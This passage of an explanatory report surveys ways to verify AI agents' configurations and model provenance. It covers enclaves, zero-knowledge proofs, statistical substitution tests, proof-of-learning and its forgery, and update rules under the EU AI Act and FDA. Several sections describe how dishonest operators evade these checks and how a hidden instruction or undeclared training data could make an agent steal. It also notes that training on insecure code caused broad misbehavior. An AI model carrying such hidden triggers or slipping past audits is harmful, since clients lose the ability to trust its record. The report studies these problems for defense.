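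To make such a proof, the operator's software rewrites the calculation as a long list of equations, roughly one for each addition or multiplication. It then encodes all the intermediate results in polynomials. Two different polynomials can agree at only a few points, so the client can check a handful of random points and almost certainly catch even one false multiplication anywhere in the calculation. *Fairly Compensated Distributed Information Retrieval and Augmentation for AI Agents* (2026) uses a common variant in which the proof is a single string that anyone can check later.

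Proofs are quick to check but slow to produce. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) cites a 2022 system that needed 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image-recognition model. Proof systems have since improved, but in 2025 Cai and colleagues still described the overhead for large language models as substantial. Schnabl and colleagues called one proof method orders of magnitude slower than their enclaves.

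A less demanding option is to prove everything about an agent except the language model. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that does this. Hu and colleagues consider it the most serious current attempt to tie an agent's identity to its configuration. The agent's identifier contains a hash of its program, a hash of its settings, and its owner's identifier, and the owner registers it on a blockchain. Before working with another party, the agent proves that its owner has passed a face check, that its settings match the registered hash, and that the registered program has carried out each step of the conversation.

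| What the agent proves | Running the program | Producing the proof | Checking the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's face matches | 9 ms | 15 s | 14 ms |
| The settings match the registered hash | 13 ms | 31 s | 28 ms |
| First step of the conversation | 17 ms | 40 s | 43 ms |
| Third step of the conversation | 15 ms | 38 s | 93 ms |

On a laptop with an Apple M1 chip, producing a proof took roughly 2,000 times as long as running the program. At that ratio, proving an answer that a language model generates in ten seconds would take more than five hours. This is only a rough guide, because proof systems designed for neural networks can be faster than the general-purpose one that Lin and colleagues used.

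Each proof the system produces also confirms the previous one, so the agent's current memory must have come from its earlier memory through the recorded steps. This prevents an operator from secretly deleting or reordering conversations. Someone could still plant false memories through ordinary requests, because the program would record those correctly too.

The agent calls its language model over the internet, so Lin and colleagues can't prove which weights produced an answer. They prove only that the answer came from a particular company's server, such as OpenAI's, and the client has to trust that company to run the model it names.

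A proof also can't show where the inputs to a calculation came from. The published formula for the face check requires only that two numerical descriptions of a face be similar enough. A thief who copied the agent's files could apparently submit the owner's stored description for both. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) acknowledges a similar gap in its own proposal, in which an auditor checks an agent by rerunning its declared model on recorded requests. A zero-knowledge version hides the requests and answers from the auditor, but it proves only that two texts are similar. It still requires trusting whoever produced the second text to have used the right model.

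### Testing the answers

Signatures, enclaves and proofs all need the operator's cooperation. Without it, a client can still send test questions to the service and compare the answers with those of the genuine model.

Tests have to compare the overall pattern of many answers, because the same model can answer the same question differently on different computers. Small differences in hardware and software can change a word and everything after it. Cai and colleagues put 100 questions to two open models with randomness switched off, and the answers from commercial services never exactly matched those the researchers got on their own computers.

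Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts that each asked the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia, and collected an average of ten answers per prompt from both the service and the genuine model. They measured the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same word fragment or character. The distance between the two sources is then

(average similarity within the genuine answers) + (average similarity within the service's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two groups)

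If both groups of answers come from the same model, the average number of matching positions is about the same within each group as between them, so the distance is close to zero. If answers match in 12 positions on average within each group but in only 9 between groups, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. To decide whether a distance is too large to be due to chance, the researchers compared the genuine model with itself many times.

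With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test detected quantized or watermarked models in a median of 77.4% of trials. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets a provider recognize its own text.) The test nearly always distinguished completely different models, but it distinguished closely related ones, such as the small and large versions of Llama 3.1, only about three quarters of the time.

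In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, using a stricter false-alarm rate of 1%. Eleven deviated from Meta's published weights, including all four from Perplexity. One of these differed from the real Llama about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Each test cost less than a dollar. Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose four services all passed, but the researchers did not share the results with any tested company before publication.

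A deviation doesn't prove fraud, because a provider may have quantized the model to save money or made a mistake in its settings. But only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that would affect the answers.

Cai and colleagues then showed that a dishonest provider could often avoid detection just by quantizing the model. When programs trained to recognize a model's style had to tell a quantized model from the original, they were right between 48.7% and 51.7% of the time, about the same as guessing. Gao's test caught quantized versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time. For larger models, it did no better than chance if the provider used the quantized version for only a fifth of the answers. Gao's median may be higher partly because it also covers cruder changes, such as watermarks and heavier quantization.

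A stronger test compares the probabilities that the model assigned to each word with those the genuine model would assign. But this requires a copy of the genuine weights, which rules out most commercial models, and a provider can stop publishing the probabilities. In March 2025, Anthropic did not offer them, and OpenAI gave them only for the 20 most likely words.

### A newer test

In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use much simpler questions to test relays, which are companies that resell access to other companies' models. They ask a relay to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colors. Each model picks some options more often than others, and the pattern differs from model to model. They ask five such questions 50 times each and compare the results with 1,000 stored answers per question from the official service.

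Suppose the genuine model chose 7 in 600 of its 1,000 answers, while the relay chose it in only 20 of 50. A standard chi-squared test gives p = 0.005, which means that an honest relay would differ this much about once in 200 tries. If the other four questions show nothing unusual, averaging all five results would bury this evidence. Miao and colleagues therefore combine the five p-values with the formula

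T = ⅕ Σ tan[π(½ − pᵢ)]

in which a very small p counts heavily and a p near one half counts for almost nothing. With one p of 0.005 and four of 0.5, T is about 12.7, which corresponds to a combined p of 0.025. The test would flag this relay, since its threshold is 0.05.

The researchers tried all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 current models for another, with 1,000 audits for each. They reported detailed success rates for four claimed models. With 250 requests per audit, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time for all four, at a cost of 0.3 to 4.8 cents. With 50 requests, it was right 97.8% of the time for a DeepSeek model and 91.5% for a GLM model.

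These rates are a poor measure of false alarms, because only one in 16 of the averaged cases involved an honest relay. A test that caught every substitute but wrongly flagged 5% of honest relays would still be right in 99.7% of those cases. A client who ran it daily on an honest relay would get about 18 false alarms a year.

Miao and colleagues also found that changing a service's configuration, for instance by adding a hidden instruction, could trigger the test even when the model stayed the same. A client who wants the whole configuration to stay fixed may welcome this, but the test can't show which part changed.

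Substitution seems to be common among the least reputable resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", which resell access to leading models without saying how they obtain it, and found that 187 research papers had used them. They tested 24 services from three of these sellers. Eleven failed an identity check, and three more differed substantially from the official model. On medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through the official service but about 37% through the three resellers.

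Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 businesses, and four had closed by the time Zhang and colleagues wrote up their results. Such a seller has little to lose from failing a test, since it can close and reopen under another name. But passing a test is weak evidence, because the seller can change models the next day.

Buyers may also get the right model but less reasoning than they paid for. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) extends such audits to how much reasoning effort a service uses on a request.

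All these tests are vulnerable to a provider that recognizes the questions. Few real customers ask for a random color 50 times, so a dishonest relay could send such requests to the genuine model and everything else to a cheap one. Clients can disguise the tests among ordinary requests, but this makes testing more expensive. The operator who wants to steal 5,000 dollars also needs the altered configuration for only one job, so a test that samples 250 other answers would almost certainly miss it.

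### What each method covers

| Method | Model weights | Instructions, tools and memory | Whom the client must trust | Cost of checking | What a cheat needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed files | The stored copy | Only those in the signed folder | The signer | Hashing the files | The signer's key, or just a different model behind the service |
| Remote attestation | Yes, if the measured software hashes them | Whatever runs inside the enclave | The chip's manufacturer and whoever inspected the software | About 3% to 15% of speed on one GPU | A way to break the chip |
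| Zero-knowledge proof | Possible, but very slow for large models | Yes for settings and recorded memory, but only the source of outside answers | Whoever inspected the program, and any outside model provider | Under 0.1 seconds, after 15 to 40 seconds of proving for a small program | A flaw in the proof system, or false inputs |
| Statistical test | Indirectly | Indirectly, without showing what changed | The source of the genuine answers | About 0.3 to 4.8 cents per audit | A way to recognize the test questions |

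For the small firm, remote attestation is probably the most practical of these, if the operator agrees to it. Each of the 200 earlier jobs would have a report with the same hash, and the firm could refuse to give an agent with a different hash access to its bank account. The operator could no longer swap the model or add a new instruction unnoticed.

But the same configuration doesn't always behave the same way. Its instructions could have included, from the first day, an order to make a false payment after the 200th job, and the hash would never change. Somebody has to read the instructions, or at least test the agent in situations where it could steal, before a matching hash is good evidence that the agent will behave honestly.

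A hash also can't distinguish minor changes from major ones, since correcting a typo produces a new hash just as replacing the model does. Hu and colleagues call this the granularity problem. Deciding which changes should end a record requires judgment, because cryptography can't determine that.

### Signatures that have to last

Almost all of these methods depend on cryptography that nobody can break. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US standards agency NIST's newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their own systems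 to these standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

Three days earlier, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies had backed the US government's call for a faster switch. They included Apple and Amazon, which both run attestation systems like those described above.

Without knowing the algorithms, outsiders can't tell whether the weaknesses affect signatures. If they do, the danger depends on how long a signature has to remain believable. An enclave's report for today's job needs to remain believable for only a few minutes, but the signatures on a track record may need to for years. If the signature algorithm were broken, a forger could backdate a false attestation, and a client in 2030 could not tell it from a genuine one signed in 2025.

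Operators and attesters can protect their existing records if they act before anyone can forge the signatures. They can sign the records again with a post-quantum algorithm, or put hashes of them in a public log that many independent parties copy. A later forgery would be missing from older copies of the log. Keys inside processors may be harder to replace, because a manufacturer can't always change a key built into a chip it has already sold.

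## Proving how a model was trained and what it derives from

A matching hash shows that the bookkeeping agent still runs the same model, but not where the model came from. The operator may have trained it, downloaded it for free, or stolen it and altered a few weights to give it a new hash.

Training could serve as a costly identity because it takes a great deal of computation, while copying the trained model takes almost none. If developers could prove that they had done the computation, the proof would be informative because it would take them little effort but be hard for a copier to produce. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) observed that developers had no way to prove this.

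Such a proof would show that somebody ran the training computation and that it produced these weights. It would not establish good conduct, because a rich developer can train a model to steal. It also wouldn't stop the developer from running one model under a thousand names, unless a registry accepted each proof only once. A registry that demanded a separate training run for every name would shut out most honest operators, who use models that somebody else trained.

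### Rerunning parts of the training

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a way to prove the effort. Training consists of many small steps. In each step, the software takes a batch of data, calculates which change to the weights W would reduce the model's error on that batch, and moves a little in that direction:

new W = old W − η × (gradient of the error on the batch)

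Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The developer saves the weights every k steps, along with the order of the data, hashes of the data, and the training settings. They then encrypt this record for the verifier, sign it, and publish it with a timestamp, so that a thief can't claim to have published it first.

To check the record, the verifier loads one set of saved weights, reruns the next k steps on the same data, and compares the result with the next saved set. The two never match exactly, because graphics processors introduce tiny random errors, so the verifier accepts any difference below a tolerance δ. For one image-recognition model, rerunning a single step gave weights that differed from the original by about 0.1% of the distance between two separately trained models. Rerunning all 78,000 steps, with the same starting weights and data order, gave a difference of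 about 96% of that distance. The verifier therefore has to check short segments rather than rerun all of training.

Doing even that for every segment would take a lot of computation, so the verifier reruns only the segments with the largest changes in each pass through the data. Jia and colleagues expected forgers who take shortcuts to produce large changes that this check would catch. If the verifier checks five segments of 12 steps in a pass of 390 steps, it repeats about 15% of the training.

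The verifier also has to check the record's starting point, because a thief could take finished weights, train them for a few more steps, and claim to have started from a lucky set of random numbers. The verifier tests whether the first weights look like random draws from the distribution the developer named. In the experiments, weights failed this test after an average of seven training steps for one model and one step for another. A fine-tuned model can't pass it, because its training starts from existing weights. Its developer also has to supply a proof for the earlier model, and that proof may depend on one for a still earlier model.

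### Why forging turned out to be cheap

All of this is useful only if forging a record costs at least as much as honest training:

expected cost of training ≤ expected cost of forging

Jia and colleagues argued that their method met this requirement because working backwards from the finished weights takes at least as much computation as training. A year later, several of the method's designers and other researchers showed that the method did not meet the requirement, in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022).

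The check tolerates some hardware noise, which can let false steps pass. Nobody understands this noise well enough to set a tolerance that admits every honest step and excludes every false one. The verifier also checks only some of the steps, so a forger who can influence which ones can do those honestly and fake the rest. Fang and colleagues exploited these weaknesses to produce records that passed the check, using a small fraction of the computation that training requires.

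A verifier could remove the second weakness by checking everything, but this would take much more computation. Even then, no one has proved that someone who knows the finished weights can't produce a valid record with less computation than training requires. Fang and colleagues found no practical way to do this, but concluded that ruling it out would require solving open problems in the theory of how neural networks learn.

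### Proving what the model learned from

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) sets the harder goal of proving to a verifier which data produced the weights. The proof should hold even against someone willing to use more computation than the original training took. This would come somewhat closer to evidence about conduct, because an auditor could see whether a developer had included, for example, material on hacking or examples of safe behavior.

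The first defense prevents the developer from choosing convenient random numbers. The developer hashes every item of data, hashes the list of those hashes together with a short number it chooses, and uses the result to generate the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character in one document changes the entire order, so a forger can't easily invent a second dataset that would have led to the same weights.

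The second defense relies on a model's tendency to remember best what it has just seen. For an item d and saved weights W, the verifier calculates

M(d, W) = (average error on unseen data) − (error on d)

This value rises sharply when the model trains on d, then slowly falls. If a developer says the model saw certain documents between the fourth and fifth sets of saved weights, the value for those documents should rise sharply in the fifth set. The verifier can test this on 1% of the data, and the two defenses together add about 1.3% to the original training computation.

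In experiments on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, these and older checks exposed records that combined two training runs, invented intermediate weights, and segments that had skipped as little as 5% of the declared data. Undeclared data is harder to find because the verifier can't test for documents it doesn't know about. Rerunning a segment reveals the extra data, but the verifier first has to pick the right segment. Choi and colleagues concede that a modest addition to a few segments would go undetected, and that their method can't yet detect backdoors. An operator might need only such an addition to make the bookkeeping agent pay a false supplier on a secret cue.

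The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the results of its own attempts, because that data doesn't exist when training starts. This is a serious gap for AI agents, since developers rely heavily on it to train them. The developer must also show the verifier the data, code and weights, and the verifier needs hardware that can reproduce parts of the run.

### Comparing the weights of two models

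Even if a developer kept no training records, others can detect that its model derives from someone else's. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compares the weights of two models to test whether they began from separate random starting points.

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of units, and their numbering is arbitrary. Swapping unit 5 with unit 900, along with their connections, leaves the model's answers unchanged. In two separately trained models, the unit that most resembles unit 5 could therefore have any number. If one model descends from the other, it will usually still be number 5. The test pairs each unit i of one model with the most similar available unit π(i) of the other and calculates the rank correlation

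r = 1 − 6 Σ[π(i) − i]² / [h(h² − 1)]

where h is the number of units. The result is 1 if every unit matches its own number, and close to 0 if the matches are random. The test then combines the evidence from all the layers.

Zhu and colleagues applied this test to 21 models with the same design as Llama 7B, which form 210 pairs. The test identified all 69 related pairs, with negligible p-values. For unrelated pairs the p-values are uniformly distributed, so a 1% threshold wrongly flags 1% of them. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number originally used to train Llama 2.

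A copier can defeat this version by shuffling the units, so Zhu and colleagues designed a second test. It matches the units twice, using two sets of internal signals that any shuffle that preserves the model's outputs should affect in the same way. If the two matchings agree, the models are related. This test also separated all 69 related pairs from the 141 others, and it worked when the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch. It could also identify which layers Meta kept when it cut Llama 3.1 8B down to make Llama 3.2 3B. However, its false-alarm rate has no mathematical guarantee, and neither test shows whether one model came from the other or both came from a third.

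### Comparing their answers

Most operators won't hand over their weights. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) test whether one model derives from another using only the models' answers. They send the suspect and its suspected parent the same random prompts and calculate the share μ on which both produce the same next token. Because unrelated models also agree sometimes, they compare the suspect with a set of control models too. They report descent only if the suspected parent agrees with the suspect significantly more often than every control does, after correcting for the number of comparisons.

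On two collections with more than 600 models in total, using 3,000 prompts per model, the test found 80% to 90% of the relationships that existed. Of the relationships it reported, 90% to 95% were real. These rates are high for such a simple test, but 5% to 10% of the reported relationships were false accusations. Most of the models in both collections were derived from a candidate parent, so that share would be larger among agents that rarely copy each other.

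With more prompts, the test found more related models but also wrongly flagged more unrelated ones, because it began to pick up similarities that had nothing to do with descent. The controls matter even more. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% on one collection and below 10% on the other.

Similar answers are weaker evidence of derivation than similar weights. Zhu and colleagues found that Llama 2's predictions were closer to those of the first Llama, which started from separate random weights, than to those of CodeLlama, which derives from Llama 2. Nikolić and colleagues also assume that nobody is trying to evade the test, as does *Stemma* (2026), a newer method that needs detailed access to the original model but only ordinary text from the suspect model.

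### Traces of the training order

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looks for traces of the order in which a model saw its training data, which two models are unlikely to share by accident. Language models retain these faint traces because they remember later examples slightly better. The title refers to a palimpsest, a parchment on which earlier writing shows through later writing.

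The test takes a sample of the original developer's training examples and compares the probability the suspect model assigns to each one with the probability an unrelated model assigns to it. It then calculates the rank correlation between the results and the training order. If the developer shuffled the data randomly, an unrelated model should not tend to assign higher probabilities to later examples, even if it trained on the same texts.

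The correlation is tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but a large sample makes it convincing. With a million examples and a correlation of 0.01, the test statistic is about 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10, a value that chance would produce less than once in 10²³ tries. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models derived from the open Pythia and OLMo families. All but six had p-values of at most about 10⁻⁸. Three of the weakest results came from models whose further training had badly damaged their general ability to predict text.

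The test also exposed an apparent error in the public documentation of a widely used Pythia model. The documentation listed the training data as the version without duplicates, but the test strongly suggested that the model was trained on the version with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰).

The main obstacle is that the tester needs the original training data in the order the model saw it, and many developers keep this secret. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only part of it, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. When they had only text from the suspect model and couldn't query it, their less compute-intensive method needed several hundred thousand tokens, so it couldn't identify the model behind a few social media posts.

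### A signature in the probabilities

*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes a way to identify a model from the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens. Just before its final layer, a model typically rescales its internal state, a vector of d numbers, to a fixed length, so all possible states lie on a sphere in d-dimensional space. The final layer converts each state into a score for every token, which stretches, rotates and shifts the sphere into an ellipsoid, the higher-dimensional equivalent of an ellipse.

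Each model's ellipse is different. To check an output, the verifier needs only one set of probabilities, and reverses the stretching, rotation and shift to see whether the result lies on the original sphere. With four open models, the true source always fitted best by several orders of magnitude, and the test could also distinguish the finished Olmo 2 from the version saved just before it.

To forge the signature with known methods, an attacker has to reconstruct the ellipse from the model's outputs. The number of queries grows roughly with d³ log d and the computing time with d⁶. Finlayson and colleagues reconstructed the ellipse of a tiny model with a d of 64. At a d of 4,096, which is common for models with around eight billion weights, the same formulas imply about half a million times as many queries and 69 billion times as much computing time.

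This makes forgery hard in practice but does not prove it impossible. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) develops a similar signature from the order in which a model ranks tokens. It points out that an attacker might fake an output without reconstructing the ellipse. Whether that can be done is an open question for both signatures.

The signature is also of limited use to a client, because checking it requires the probabilities of at least d tokens, which many services don't reveal, and the parameters of the final layer. A developer could share those parameters with a trusted auditor, but anyone who has them can forge the signature by producing outputs that fit the ellipse. It therefore can't replace an ordinary digital signature on a public record.

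### Fingerprints added on purpose

Developers can also plant a *fingerprint* during training, for example by teaching the model to answer a secret random phrase with another secret phrase. If a suspect model gives the same answer, it almost certainly descends from the original. The test needs few resources and no training data, and it works through an ordinary chat window.

But the developer has to alter the model in advance, whereas the training order and the ellipse leave traces anyway. The phrase also has to stay secret, because once the developer reveals it to prove a case, copiers can train their models not to respond to it. Someone could also teach the phrase to a cheap, unrelated model and claim that it is related to the famous one.

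The table compares how these methods handle three common ways of reusing a model. *Merging* combines the weights or layers of several models, and *distillation* trains one model on another's answers.

| Method | Fine-tuning | Merging | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | Needs the earlier model's proof as well | Has no procedure for it | The new model can have a valid proof of its own |
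| Comparing weights | Worked after 750 billion more tokens | Found parts copied from another model | Finds nothing if the new model had its own random start |
| Comparing answers | Found 80% to 90% of derived models | No separate error rate | May notice a resemblance but can't explain it |
| Training order | Strong evidence for all but six models | Worked on averages of fine-tuned models | Unmeasured |
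| Ellipse | Survives only if the final layer stays the same | Changes if the final layer changes | The new model has its own ellipse |
| Planted fingerprint | Meant to survive, but can fade | Uncertain | Probably lost unless the copied answers contain it |

### Copying behavior without copying weights

Distillation is the hardest case. The operator of a bookkeeping agent could send a rival's agent 100,000 bookkeeping problems, save the answers, and train a new model on them from random starting weights. The new model may do the job almost as well, but its weights have no connection with the rival's, and Zhu and colleagues explicitly count such a model as independent. They did link GPT-2 with DistilGPT2, a smaller model distilled from it, but under their definition the two are related because they share weights, not because one learned from the other's answers.

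The operator could even present an honest proof-of-learning. It would show every step of the training, but not the much larger effort behind the answers in the training data. Proof-of-training-data would reveal those answers to the verifier, but the method doesn't show who wrote them.

The only remaining evidence is that the two models behave alike. An investigator may find a shared mistake too strange to be a coincidence, or a planted phrase that was copied along with the answers. But if the operator mixes answers from several models and rewrites them, the copy may be indistinguishable from a model that learned the same bookkeeping rules independently. An operator may also leave no distinguishing evidence by instructing an ordinary model to imitate the rival instead of training a copy.

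Tests of descent are therefore more useful for confirming a relationship an operator wants to prove than for finding one it wants to hide. If the bookkeeping agent's operator says its model is a lightly fine-tuned version of a well-tested one, the small firm can have an auditor compare the weights.

These tests are much harder to use against an operator who steals $5,000 and returns under a new name. If the new agent runs on the same model as the old one, comparing their weights will show that they are related. But if that model derives from a popular free one, the test will also flag every honest agent built on the free model.

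## When an update, sale or copy should reset a record

Even a client who can tell that an agent's configuration has changed has to decide how much of the old record still counts.

If every change resets the record, the bookkeeping agent's operator loses standing worth 4,000 dollars with each update. With monthly updates, the operator would lose 48,000 dollars a year, and an agent that does fewer than 200 jobs a month would never count as established. The operator would have good reason to delay security fixes or hide them. If no change resets the record, the operator can earn trust with one system, then replace it with a different one and keep the trust.

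Some older formulas for rating software agents don't account for changes in an agent over time. Hu and colleagues point out that the Beta Reputation System treats an agent's chance of behaving well as fixed, and that TRAVOS gives the oldest job the same weight as the latest.

### Four rules for updates

| Rule | What happens after an update | Burden on honest operators | How a cheat could get around it |
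|---|---|---|---|
| Full reset | The agent starts again as a newcomer | $4,000 of standing per update | Hide the update |
| Discounted record | Old jobs count for less | Somewhat worse terms for a while | Make a harmful change look minor |
| Re-testing what changed | The record stands if the agent passes new tests | The cost of the tests | Put the harm where nobody tests |
| Separate records | The configuration's record restarts and the operator's continues | Proving who the operator is | Return through another company or person |

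To see what a discount does, suppose a client estimates an agent's success rate as

(w × old successes + new successes + 1) / (w × old jobs + new jobs + 2)

where w is the weight of a job done before the update. The added 1 and 2 stand for one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so that an agent without any record gets an estimate of 50%. With a w of 0.1, the bookkeeping agent's 200 flawless jobs count as 20.

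| Weight of old jobs | Just after the update | After 30 new jobs without a failure | After 30 new jobs with three failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no reset) | 99.5% | 99.6% | 98.3% |
| 0.1 | 95.5% | 98.1% | 92.3% |
| 0 (full reset) | 50.0% | 96.9% | 87.5% |

If the updated agent fails one job in ten, the undiscounted record shows almost no sign of it. The discounted record comes much closer to the true failure rate, and discounting does little harm to a good agent.

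The weight of 0.1 is a guess, and a client who knows how such updates usually turn out can do better. Suppose nine updates in ten are harmless and leave the agent failing one job in 200, while the tenth makes it fail one in five. A failure on the first job after an update then lowers the client's confidence that the update was harmless from 90% to 18%. If the first twenty jobs all succeed instead, that confidence rises from 90% to 99.9%, so the agent needs a short probation rather than another 200 jobs.

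Re-testing can be faster still, since an agent can work through 300 new problems in an afternoon. If it makes no mistakes, the client can be about 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time on problems of that kind. But it's hard to know which kinds to test. Hu and colleagues cite an experiment in which training a model to write insecure code made it misbehave on unrelated requests. After a change to the weights, a client should probably test much more than the behavior the developer meant to change.

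None of this helps against an operator who updates the agent in order to steal, because the first failure would be the theft. It makes sense here to keep separate records for the configuration and the operator. After an update, the 200 jobs are weaker evidence of how the agent will perform, but the operator still loses its standing if it steals. Clients can therefore restart the configuration's record and keep complaints and thefts on the operator's.

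A third record could follow the underlying model. Hu and colleagues cite an index in which most agents rely on just three model families, so evidence about a new model would build up quickly. That evidence would be of little use in judging any one operator, since honest and dishonest operators can use the same model.

### What the EU AI Act treats as a new system

Product regulators have faced a similar problem for decades. The EU AI Act applies their approach to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. These need a *conformity assessment*, a check that they meet the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight.

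The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a change as a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43*, the system then needs a new assessment. The European Commission's *Recital 128* lists a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance. It exempts changes that result from a system's continued learning in use, if the provider determined and assessed them in advance.

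A developer can therefore make any change that it planned and assessed at the start, or any unplanned change that doesn't affect compliance or purpose, without a new assessment. When a new assessment is required, the provider carries it out itself for most listed uses, including hiring, which makes it less of an obstacle.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It left the definition of a substantial modification unchanged. Systems already on the market by the relevant date stay exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Further copies of an exempt system are also exempt. This gives developers a reason to leave old designs unchanged, which is the drawback of any rule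 that makes updates burdensome.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, describes how unclear it can be whether a change counts as a substantial modification. In one example, a retailer buys a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also uses it to judge employees for promotion and adds video analysis, this is likely to be a substantial modification. If the vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer one that changes the tool's accuracy, the classification depends on what the vendor anticipated in the first assessment. Providers can therefore give themselves more room for later changes by defining that assessment broadly.

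The EU's general guide to product rules, which CERRE cites, doesn't require repeating tests on aspects that a modification leaves unaffected. CERRE's hospital example shows why this can be risky. One system estimates patients' surgical risk, and another uses that estimate to decide when to raise an alarm after the operation. A planned update to the first can make the second less reliable, even though the second is unchanged. An agent's record can likewise go out of date when another agent it relies on changes.

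The Commission was still preparing guidelines on this in June 2026. Its research service, the JRC, has described ways to measure how much a modified general-purpose model differs from the original, either by comparing the two models' abilities and answers or by using features of the modification process as a proxy. Such a measure could also help clients decide how much to discount the earlier record, though a small average difference can hide a dangerous new behavior.

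### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices use a *predetermined change control plan* to get approval for future changes. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that makers of AI devices describe the changes they plan, how they will develop and test them, and what effects they expect. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device.

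Under *§ 360e–4* of the U.S. Code, the maker can then carry out any change consistent with the plan without another application. The device must also be safe and effective without the changes, and the FDA may require the maker to report if the device stops working as intended. Changes outside the plan need a new submission if they could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Minor ones generally need only a note in the maker's records. According to the December 2024 edition of the FDA guidance, a plan can cover changes made by people or automatically by software.

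The obvious way to abuse such a plan is to list every possible change. The FDA's 2024 draft guidance for all devices allows "only a few, specific modifications that can be verified and validated", as quoted by the law firm King & Spalding.

Under the American law, makers often get a new device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an older one. If the older device has changed under a plan, they must compare theirs with the version from before those changes. A similar rule would help with agents that change in small steps. If each update is allowed to lower accuracy by one percentage point from the previous version, ten updates can lower it by ten points. Comparing every version with the one that earned the record would expose the decline.

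The bookkeeping agent's operator could publish such a plan. It might allow monthly updates within one model family if an outside attester tests each version on 300 new problems, and require a new record if the agent gains permission to approve its own payments. The FDA can punish a maker who departs from its plan, but the small firm can only stop using the agent, so the operator's plan can be no more reliable than the attester.

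### Buying a good name

A sale can replace the operator without changing the configuration. Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name? Reputation as a Tradeable Asset*, models firms whose only asset is their name. Some sellers are good and others bad, and clients can judge them only by the name's past results. Clients pay more to a name with a good history, so a newcomer will buy it from a retiring owner, in a sale that clients don't see.

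Tadelis proved that there is no equilibrium in which only good sellers buy good names. A good name is worth more to a good seller in one respect, because they can maintain it for longer. But a bad seller may have more to gain from buying one, because they usually can't build a good record from scratch as a good seller can.

The same can happen with the bookkeeping agent's name. A competent, honest operator would pay at most 4,000 dollars for it, because building the same standing costs no more than that. An operator whose agent can't keep books can't build that standing, but if it plans to steal 5,000 dollars, it can offer 4,500 for the name and still profit.

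A good name is still useful evidence of competence when only a few have been sold. Suppose 95% of operators who earned a good name are competent, but only 20% of those who bought one. If one good name in ten has been sold, a client can be 87.5% confident that the operator behind one is competent. If half have been sold, that confidence falls to 57.5%. Once it is no higher than the client's confidence in a newcomer, the client has no reason to pay extra for a good name.

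Resetting the record at every sale would prevent this, but a retiring operator would then lose nothing by damaging the record. In a later paper, *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* (2002), Tadelis found that a market for names can give owners near retirement as much reason to work hard as young ones. He also found that society can be worse off if clients observe the sales. A reasonable compromise would let the buyer keep the configuration's record if the configuration is unchanged, but require the buyer to start a new record as its operator.

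According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, selling an agent's token on an ERC-8004 registry clears the account listed to receive the agent's payments. But the ratings are tied to the agent's number, so the buyer gets them too. The owner can also change the linked file that describes the agent, so a buyer could offer a different service under the old ratings.

These transfers are public, unlike the sales in Tadelis's model, so a client can discount ratings from before the latest transfer. But an owner can hide a sale by handing over the account's secret key, or by selling the company that holds the key. Clients would notice only if somebody kept checking who the principal was.

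### Names that cost nothing to take over

If a theft ruins a name, a buyer who paid 4,000 dollars for it at least loses that money, while someone who picked up an abandoned name for free loses nothing.

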